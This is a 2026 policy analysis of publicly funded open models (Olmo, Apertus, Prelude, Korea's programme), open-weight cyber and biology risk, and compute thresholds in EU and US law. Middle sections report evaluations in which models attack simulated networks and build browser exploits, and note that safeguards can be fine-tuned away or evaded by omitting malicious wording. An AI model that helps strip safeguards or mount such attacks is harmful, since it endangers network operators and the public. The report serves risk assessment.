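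The NSF paid its share of the Ai2 award from a programme for research infrastructure too big for an ordinary grant and too small to be a national facility. Teams at the universities of Washington, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Hawaii at Hilo are also working on the project. The agreement calls for fully open models that are trained on scientific data and literature and can handle images as well as text.

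Ai2's project page, *NSF OMAI*, lists Olmo 3 in November 2025, Molmo 2 in December, a family of coding agents in January 2026 and Olmo Hybrid in March. These models are small by commercial standards and are interesting largely for their efficiency. An eight-billion-weight version of Molmo 2 beat the original 72-billion-weight Molmo on important tests. The seven-billion-weight Olmo Hybrid combines two ways of processing text and in some cases needed about half as much training data as its predecessors.

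All of these came out before the project's main purchase, a cluster of Nvidia's B300 processors, began operating in May 2026, so it is too early to say what the cluster has added. Ai2 says it cares more about how well researchers use and share the machine than about raw scale, and its latest release fits that priority. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents five fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, all trained by the same recipe. Researchers can compare them to see how a model's behaviour changes with size, as they have done with Pythia since 2023. Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November, at the start of a week in which it also released research agents and other tools.

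### Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre first released Switzerland's Apertus AI model in September 2025. Its public support includes a large amount of time on Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the project uses a significant share of the country's public computing resources and that its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges disagreement about the allocation.

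Apertus's developers publish the training data, code and process, and license the models for research and commercial use. Version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026 in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights, follows instructions better and can work with images and audio, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

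People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but Lavrovsky knew of only about 70 deployments outside the project, along with more than a hundred derivative models. The deployments are probably a better measure of its value than the downloads. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, including immigration files that it doesn't want to send to a commercial provider. A newsroom in Basel runs it locally to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

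Other users have found it too weak. The Zurich agency Liip tried it in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. On real user traffic in July and August 2026, Apertus 1.5 averaged 3.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 4.81, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5*. In the first half of the year, Apertus 1.0 had averaged 3.73 and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, 4.44. Apertus improved, but the gap grew from 0.71 to 0.82 because Liip had also upgraded the closed model. On another of Liip's measures, the gap narrowed from 30 points to 27. The samples are small and the questions differed, so neither change means much, but Apertus was still well behind after a year of work.

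OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, a little over half of it from the EU, and trains its models on European public supercomputers. In December 2026 it released its first official model, Prelude 9B, which has about nine billion weights. The consortium trained it on roughly ten trillion word-pieces, using 1,024 processors on the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. The release includes intermediate checkpoints, training code, logs and evaluation results under a permissive licence, but the consortium was still preparing the data from the last phase of training.

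Prelude, which OpenEuroLLM calls experimental, is a base model. It continues text but has not been trained to hold a conversation or refuse dangerous requests. It is among the strongest of the open models the consortium compared on multilingual tests, and in English it roughly matches other fully open models of its size. A version tuned to follow instructions is due within weeks.

### South Korea's competition

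South Korea has run its programme as a knockout competition. The science ministry chose five teams in 2025 and aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI, then changed its rules to admit the startup Motif. In August it eliminated Motif, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, according to Lee (2026), *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

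Motif scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. It scored 47, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. The ministry gave benchmarks 40 points out of 100, expert assessments 35 and user evaluations 25, so openness was not a separate criterion. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif complained the scoring formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four. The ministry replied that it wanted models people would use, and that the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand. Both positions are reasonable, but the dispute shows how hard it is to pick the "best" model without first deciding what the model is for.

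In the second half of 2026, the three remaining teams are receiving processors with a six-month rental value of about 120 billion won ($89 million), according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (An, 2026). The ministry is due to choose two finalists in February 2027.

The surviving teams are unlikely to reach the original target. Motif's score of 47 ranked tenth in the world in August, and the best surviving team scored 79% of that figure. Officials now admit that the field has changed, especially since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and say they want to bring the programme's models closer to the open-weight models used worldwide. Nam reports that the programme will shift towards models for particular industries.

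The new frontier project begins in March 2027. The government would take an equity stake, possibly in a company formed for the purpose, and participating companies would have to match its investment. Besides the data, the plan includes 3.9 trillion won ($2.9 billion) for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. Officials hope to compete with the leading Chinese open models.

Two Korean academics quoted in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) are doubtful about the two-track strategy. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to switch to the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little reason to continue the older programme. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the older programme also aimed for the frontier when it began, and that the frontier will have moved again by next year. The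 science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, responds that the two programmes meet different needs, and that the new one is aimed at cybersecurity threats and unsolved problems.

### The budgets beside a frontier training run

Companies seldom publish what a training run costs, but Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and that 9.6% of it, roughly $480 million, went to that year's final training runs. That sum covers several models, so a single run cost less. It excludes the experiments and salaries behind them, and the figure is two years old.

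| Programme | Money | As a share of $480 million |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre, five years | $35 million | 7% |
| OpenEuroLLM, all sources | €37.4 million | About 9% |
| Processors for three Korean teams, six months | $89 million | 19% |
| NSF regional hubs | $100 million | 21% |
| Ai2, including Nvidia's share | $152 million | 32% |
| South Korea's frontier project, before private matching | $3.5 billion | More than seven times |

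The 32% figure overstates Ai2's position relative to OpenAI, because the award also has to pay for staff and exploratory work. Exploratory work took 82% of the computing for Olmo 3. If Ai2 spent the entire $152 million on computing and divided it in the same way, it would have about $27 million for final runs, or 6% of OpenAI's figure.

The difference in training compute is larger still. Training Prelude took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, estimated at six per parameter per token. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, around 180 times as many.

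The models perform about as well as their budgets would suggest. Federico Magnolfi of the Swiss firm Artificialy, which uses Apertus extensively, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for the leading open-weight models, although it measured only cyber capability. In the Apertus team's own benchmarks, its original 70-billion-parameter model also scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Publicly funded models therefore trail both the free models that companies release and the best closed models. Motif came closest to being an exception, but it had joined the Korean programme only that year, so it is hard to say how much public funding contributed to its score.

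More money would not close the whole gap, because full openness has drawbacks, as the OSI argued when it declined to require the release of every dataset. Apertus uses public data that others can check and that meets copyright requirements. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, whose team has adapted Apertus, told Ibrahim that truly open developers have to do without some data and that this makes their models less capable. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, says the project isn't trying to compete with private companies' frontier models, so it seems fair to judge it by its own aims.

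### Science, training and languages

The programmes' strongest claim to success is in reproducible science. Yuan He, then at Oxford, led a study of why a language model may recognise a fact stated in one direction but miss it when it is stated in the other. The researchers counted how often each name appeared in Olmo's training text and found that the model did better when the sentence began with the more common name. Yuan He told Ai2 that full openness had made the work possible. AI Singapore similarly said it chose Apertus because its researchers needed to know exactly what data the model was trained on.

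Public programmes plausibly also train people, though the evidence for this is weaker. The NSF says that the NAIRR pilot has supported thousands of innovators and students, but that count doesn't show what they learned or whether they would have found computing power elsewhere. Apertus and OpenEuroLLM have also given European researchers experience of building a large model from start to finish. Some of them may later take that experience to a closed laboratory, which would still be a return on the funding, though perhaps not the one the funders intended.

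Companies have left public programmes the most room in local languages. About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, and it covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. Persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (October 2026) reported that Apertus had become much better at translating into Romansh, with help from a translation system built by the language's umbrella organisation. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages. Prelude's developers, however, gave 80% of its training mix to English, mathematics and code, and say that it performs best in languages with plenty of text.

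None of these benefits depends on matching the best models, and so far the programmes have avoided the hardest question about openness. Prelude has no safeguards, and its developers warn people not to deploy it as a chatbot without adding some. This is reasonable for a research model with nine billion weights. South Korea's frontier project would be a much harder case if it succeeded and published its weights, because the minister wants a model capable enough to help with cyber defence, and the same skills are useful for attack.

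## Does publishing powerful weights add risk that a restriction would remove?

The models that governments have paid for so far are too weak to worry most security officials. The argument for restricting open weights concerns more capable models, and it has four premises:

1. Some models can give serious help to people planning cyber or biological attacks.
2. Nobody can recall published weights, and the safeguards inside them do not reliably last.
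3. The help goes beyond what attackers could get from existing models and other sources.
4. A national restriction on publishing weights would reduce that help.

Even if all four are true, a restriction is justified only if it prevents more harm than it causes to researchers, smaller companies and the people who defend networks. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the most capable open models and prepare to act if the evidence changed. Two years later there is much more evidence, most of it about cyber attacks.

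### What capable models can do for an attacker

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) reported that neither OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b nor its stronger closed model o3 could get through any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Eleven months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The four publicly released models that had finished it in earlier tests were all closed.

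The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone has given it a way in. Real networks are often harder than The Last Ones, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that its designers deliberately left. Kimi K3 also did much worse than the best closed models at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The best closed models gained full control with an average of 20 out of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

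By October an open-weight model could do some of this too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to plant a malicious website and get people to visit it. This is a real obstacle, but criminals have plenty of experience with both steps.

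The evidence on biology is thinner, because nobody can test directly whether a model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Developers instead test parts of the work, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. In July 2025 OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology, the level it uses for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government institutes now treat a major attack of this kind as a credible concern.

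The main official evidence on open models is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model, answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave. A confident wrong answer would have scored as well as a correct one, so the result is stronger evidence of weak safeguards than of dangerous knowledge. It is reasonable to accept that open models can now help with attacks on poorly defended computers. Serious help with biological weapons is plausible, but no published test of an open model comes close to showing it.

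### Weights that nobody can recall

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) bases its recommendations on the fact that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes some of the most capable open weights in the world, so closed-model companies are no longer the only ones making this point.

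After release, the only protections left are those inside the weights, mainly the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's researchers found that they could retrain gpt-oss to refuse almost nothing, with no loss of general ability. Attackers don't need the skill to do this themselves because, as Tse and colleagues explain, one competent team can strip the safeguards and repost the altered model for everyone else.

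Even the original model can refuse inconsistently. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but none of ten tasks that had it develop exploits step by step. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found the same model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. The two findings are consistent if the model refuses mainly because of openly malicious wording, which an attacker can leave out.

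A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers used a keyword list to flag training documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In another, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored some. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

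They then tried to teach the filtered models the information that had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million word-pieces of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, and none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined supplying the information with retraining.

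The filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered some hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut, the two did about equally well on biology. Filtering is probably less suited to cyber risk, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. Nobody has shown that filtering works at the size of Kimi K3, but it accounts for under 1% of the training cost, so a publicly funded project has little reason not to try it.

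Some practical limits remain after release. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most people would rent it, and the rental company may notice what they are doing. But renting is cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for similar closed models.

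Developers can also delay releasing a model's weights, a step they cannot undo. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 to finish its safety work. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got hosted access, and the weights came last. This gave some defenders a head start, but Epoch AI was still able to build its Firefox attacks with the model afterwards.

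### Marginal risk, and one model put to the test

A dangerous ability matters less if attackers already have it from somewhere else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond that from existing models or other technologies. In symbols,

marginal risk = *R*(with the release) − *R*(without it),

where *R* is the expected harm. The second term covers everything else an attacker could use, including older open models, search engines, hired experts and closed models that can be tricked into helping.

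OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the fullest published attempt to estimate the added risk before a release. Wallace and colleagues considered a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They did what that attacker might do, removing the model's refusals and training it further in biology and hacking. They then compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's own o3.

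In biology, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, and it did worse than o3 on all the hacking tests. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights after finding that even the altered version did not reach the "High" level in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also concludes that on most biology tests some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

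The answer depends heavily on what attackers could have used without the release. For the biology comparison, the researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. If the public safeguards worked even moderately well, that comparison makes gpt-oss look less risky than it was. But the researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. OpenAI was also judging its own product. The conclusion still seems right for August 2025, since the differences were small in both comparisons.

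The same test gives a more worrying result for Kimi K3. The best open-weight model before it, GLM-5.2, reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average. Kimi K3 averaged six steps more and sometimes finished, so people can now download a meaningfully more capable model. The best closed models averaged 28.5 steps, but the institutes had switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, while the public gets them with the safeguards on. An attacker would therefore get fewer than 28.5 steps out of a closed model, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many fewer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) accordingly lists the added risk of open models relative to closed ones as unclear.

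Marginal risk has a weakness when many developers release models in turn. Suppose each compares its model with the previous release and finds a small increase. Let *R*₀ be the risk before the first release and *R*ₙ the risk after the *n*th. Then

(*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) = *R*ₙ − *R*₀.

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even when every developer reports its own truthfully. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and OpenAI's researchers warn about this. The remedy is to judge a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds, which means someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

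Experience since the release of GLM-5.3 offers a rough check on the predictions. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that little had changed. On 30 October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that people called "Black October", Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. Lambert now expects a costly period in which the industry has to change how it works with software, well short of the disaster some people had predicted.

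This record is weak evidence either way. A large number of disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, and it doesn't show which models anyone used. Developers also can't see what people do with downloaded weights, so if attackers were using GLM-5.3 heavily, the public might not find out for some time.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare if they can use the best closed models and attackers cannot. Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure different abilities.

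| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | Prominent benchmarks | Less than a year |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
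| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its July figure suggested that open models were catching up. Epoch AI's October figure is slightly higher, but it uses a different scale and a different model, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability between open and closed models. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared, and warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open models would match them. A six-month lag may leave defenders with little to do if progress is slow, but could leave them with thousands of newly discoverable flaws to fix if it includes a jump like those in April.

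People draw opposite conclusions from the short lag. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read this as an admission that governments can no longer limit AI's hacking abilities to friendly users. If so, the lag is more a reason for defenders to prepare quickly than a reason for secrecy. But a restriction that lengthened the lag would also give defenders more time, so restricting weights is compatible with preparing defences.

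### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3 made this a public dispute. Some American officials wanted to act against Chinese open models, and on 24 July 2026 much of the technology industry objected in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations signed. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposes prohibiting them. It also asks the government to expand researchers' access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks.

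Almost every signatory had something to gain.

| Group | Some signatories | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Organisations that run their own models need processors and servers |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Hugging Face | They can serve models that they did not pay to train |
| Developers that publish weights | Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI | Restrictions could stop their own releases |
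| Companies that build on models | Perplexity, Replit, Notion, Uber | Free weights lower their costs and help them bargain with closed-model suppliers |
| Security companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | They can adapt open models for their products, and more attacks mean more demand |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | They own shares in startups that use or publish open models |
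| Developers of leading closed models | Google, OpenAI | They also publish some weights, and Google sells cloud computing, but open models compete with their main products |
| Non-profits | EleutherAI, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation | They have no shareholders, but their work and funding depend on open software |

Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so a little later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Lambert's newsletter also signed. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused it of using safety to protect its business. OpenAI's position is less clear, since Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open models. Both sides have so much money at stake that their motives are a poor guide to who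 is right.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He acknowledged that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like Anthropic from competition, but said it would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

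The sharpest disagreement is over whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants tests to settle it. The letter's argument is incomplete because defenders can also use closed models, sometimes before anyone else, so openness adds only the help that closed models don't give them. Some of that help is real, as Hugging Face found when a closed model blocked its investigation of a break-in. But the lag that gives defenders time to prepare exists only because the best models start out closed.

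In software, a defender who finds a flaw first can remove it for good. But users are protected only once they install the fix, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that a published fix can help attackers find the flaw. Open models therefore probably help organisations that update quickly and hurt those that don't, such as a small hospital with old equipment and one technician.

Biological defences can't be updated as quickly as software. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and other defences take years even in a crisis. If models reach that point, giving everyone the same model would not let defenders catch up, because vaccine makers would still need factories, trials and time. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help, but it doesn't depend on open weights. The weak part of the argument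 is the premise that models could give this much help. Amodei offers no measurement showing that any model can, and the 2025 tests found models well short of experts in the practical troubleshooting that such work requires.

The letter's argument about concentration is stronger. It argues that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The export order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June is a good example. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the order required a licence for access by any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

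Amodei's main fear about power, by contrast, is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for conquest or repression, perhaps with a model it trains in secret and never releases. Publishing weights neither causes nor prevents that. It does limit the power of a few companies over their customers, but the low prices of open models in 2025 showed that models somewhat behind the frontier can provide much of this competition. A restriction on only the most dangerous models would therefore reduce competition less than the letter implies. But abilities at the frontier today will be ordinary in a year or two, so a restriction with a fixed threshold would gradually cover models on which many businesses and laboratories rely.

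### Chinese releases and the reach of American law

The open models that have caused the most concern in 2026 are Chinese. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year and counts more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family. Downloads are a poor measure of use, as the article acknowledges, but they show how easily people could switch. The article argues that stopping American companies from publishing weights would slow Chinese progress very little and send users to Chinese models.

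American officials have considered acting against those models directly. In July Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence, were "on the table". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes other options that officials have weighed, including issuing an advisory against using Chinese models and making companies that host them liable for security breaches.

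These measures would mostly affect people who obey the law. Blacklisting Moonshot could stop an American bank from using Kimi K3 but would not delete the weights from a criminal's computer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Brookings, the Washington think tank, warns that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) also opposes an outright ban, because Chinese models currently do work that American laboratories' products don't, such as analysing a live attack. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a "terrible idea" but says the developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else.

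Controls on chips take effect before there are any weights to copy. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such data centres had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia processors abroad without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

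If that is accurate, the rule could lengthen the lag more than any American limit on publishing. But it slows harmless models along with dangerous ones and does nothing about the weights already in circulation. Just Security points out that Chinese companies have kept releasing better models despite earlier chip controls, so Moonshot's expectation may be too pessimistic.

Webster writes that the Chinese government certainly can stop companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both more open source and "security and controllability", and Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Webster thinks fear of dissidents is an unlikely reason for a crackdown, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely. Cyber attacks on Chinese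 interests are a more plausible reason.

Uren mentions reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models. Z.ai has also endorsed a framework under which developers should suspend a release if the model crosses a "red line", such as a set level of danger in biology. That commitment is voluntary and leaves much to judgement, but it gives American officials something to discuss with their Chinese counterparts. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible, since China would suffer from a pandemic too.

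Foreign releases undermine a national restriction more for some models than for others. Suppose the United States stops a developer from publishing a model, and someone abroad publishes an equally capable one *L* months later. If publication would add expected harm *h* per month, the restriction prevents at most *L* × *h* of expected harm.

When equally good Chinese weights are already available, *L* is zero and the restriction prevents nothing, though it still burdens researchers and businesses. When the model is at the closed frontier, Epoch AI estimates that *L* is currently about six or seven months for cyber abilities. Defenders could fix many serious flaws in that time if they had access to the model and acted promptly. In biology, the same delay would leave most defences unfinished, but it would postpone a potentially far greater harm. Most American companies with frontier models already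 keep them closed for commercial reasons, so a legal restriction would change the outcome only for a developer that would otherwise publish.

An agreement that included China could make *L* much longer, but probably not permanent. Wallace and colleagues expect that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach the level OpenAI calls "High", and more countries and companies would then be able to produce them. *L* is already zero for the fully open models that governments fund today, such as Olmo and Apertus, and an attacker who lost access to them would download a better model.

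## What the law counts as a frontier model, and whom it exempts

A law that restrains dangerous models but exempts Olmo and Apertus needs a way to tell them apart. Legislators have tried measuring the computing used to train a model, its developer's revenue, and the model's performance on tests of dangerous abilities. Only the tests come close to measuring danger, but they are the hardest to write into a statute.

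### Compute, revenue and tested capability

Training compute is the most common measure, largely because a developer can work it out before training begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for ability. An old, inefficiently trained model can exceed a threshold that a newer and better one stays under. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, makes compute a worse proxy, because under the Commission's guidelines the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total. New York's legislators originally included distilled models in their law but left them out of the final version, according to MultiState's *New York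 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

A fixed numerical threshold also becomes outdated. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributed the models in the EU's top category to a handful of companies. By April 2026, tens of models were about to cross the same threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

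California and New York set thresholds for both compute and revenue, and put most duties on developers that take in more than $500 million a year. This spares start-ups the cost of compliance, although a start-up's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. The revenue test also fits universities badly. A research university with a hospital can take in several billion dollars a year, so under the plain wording of California's statute it might count as a large developer if it trained a frontier model, while a well-funded start-up with few customers would not.

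A capability test can include a small model that is good at hacking and exempt a huge one that isn't. But developers learn the result only after they have paid for the training, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. The test also measures only the abilities its designers chose. The American review uses a classified benchmark for cyber abilities, so a model that was useless at hacking but could help someone grow a dangerous virus would fall below its threshold. A university laboratory can't run a classified benchmark on its own model, so it has to rely on the government to share the result.

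The EU uses compute as a proxy for capability. Its top category is for models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the law presumes that a model belongs there if its compute is above the threshold. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* lists the criteria for doing so, which include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

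### How large a public project would have to be

The EU sets two thresholds for training compute. A model trained with more than 10²³ operations (FLOP) normally counts as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If its training used more than 10²⁵, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk". California and New York each have a single threshold of 10²⁶.

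For an ordinary language model, the Commission accepts the rule of thumb

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the training compute, *P* the number of weights and *D* the number of word-pieces in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion word-pieces, about the size of the original Apertus, takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is 63% of the EU's upper threshold and about 6% of the American one.

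| Model | Weights | Word-pieces | FLOP | In the EU | In California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small university model (invented) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Below both lines | Not a frontier model |
| Prelude 9B | About 9 billion | About 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | General-purpose | Not a frontier model |
| The example above | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Not a frontier model |
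| Larger public model (invented) | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| National flagship (invented) | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model |

A model with far more weights doesn't always take much more computation to train, because many large models use only some of their weights for each word-piece. The rule then applies only to the weights in use. A model with a trillion weights that uses 40 billion at a time, trained on 30 trillion word-pieces, takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, only slightly more than the 70-billion-weight model.

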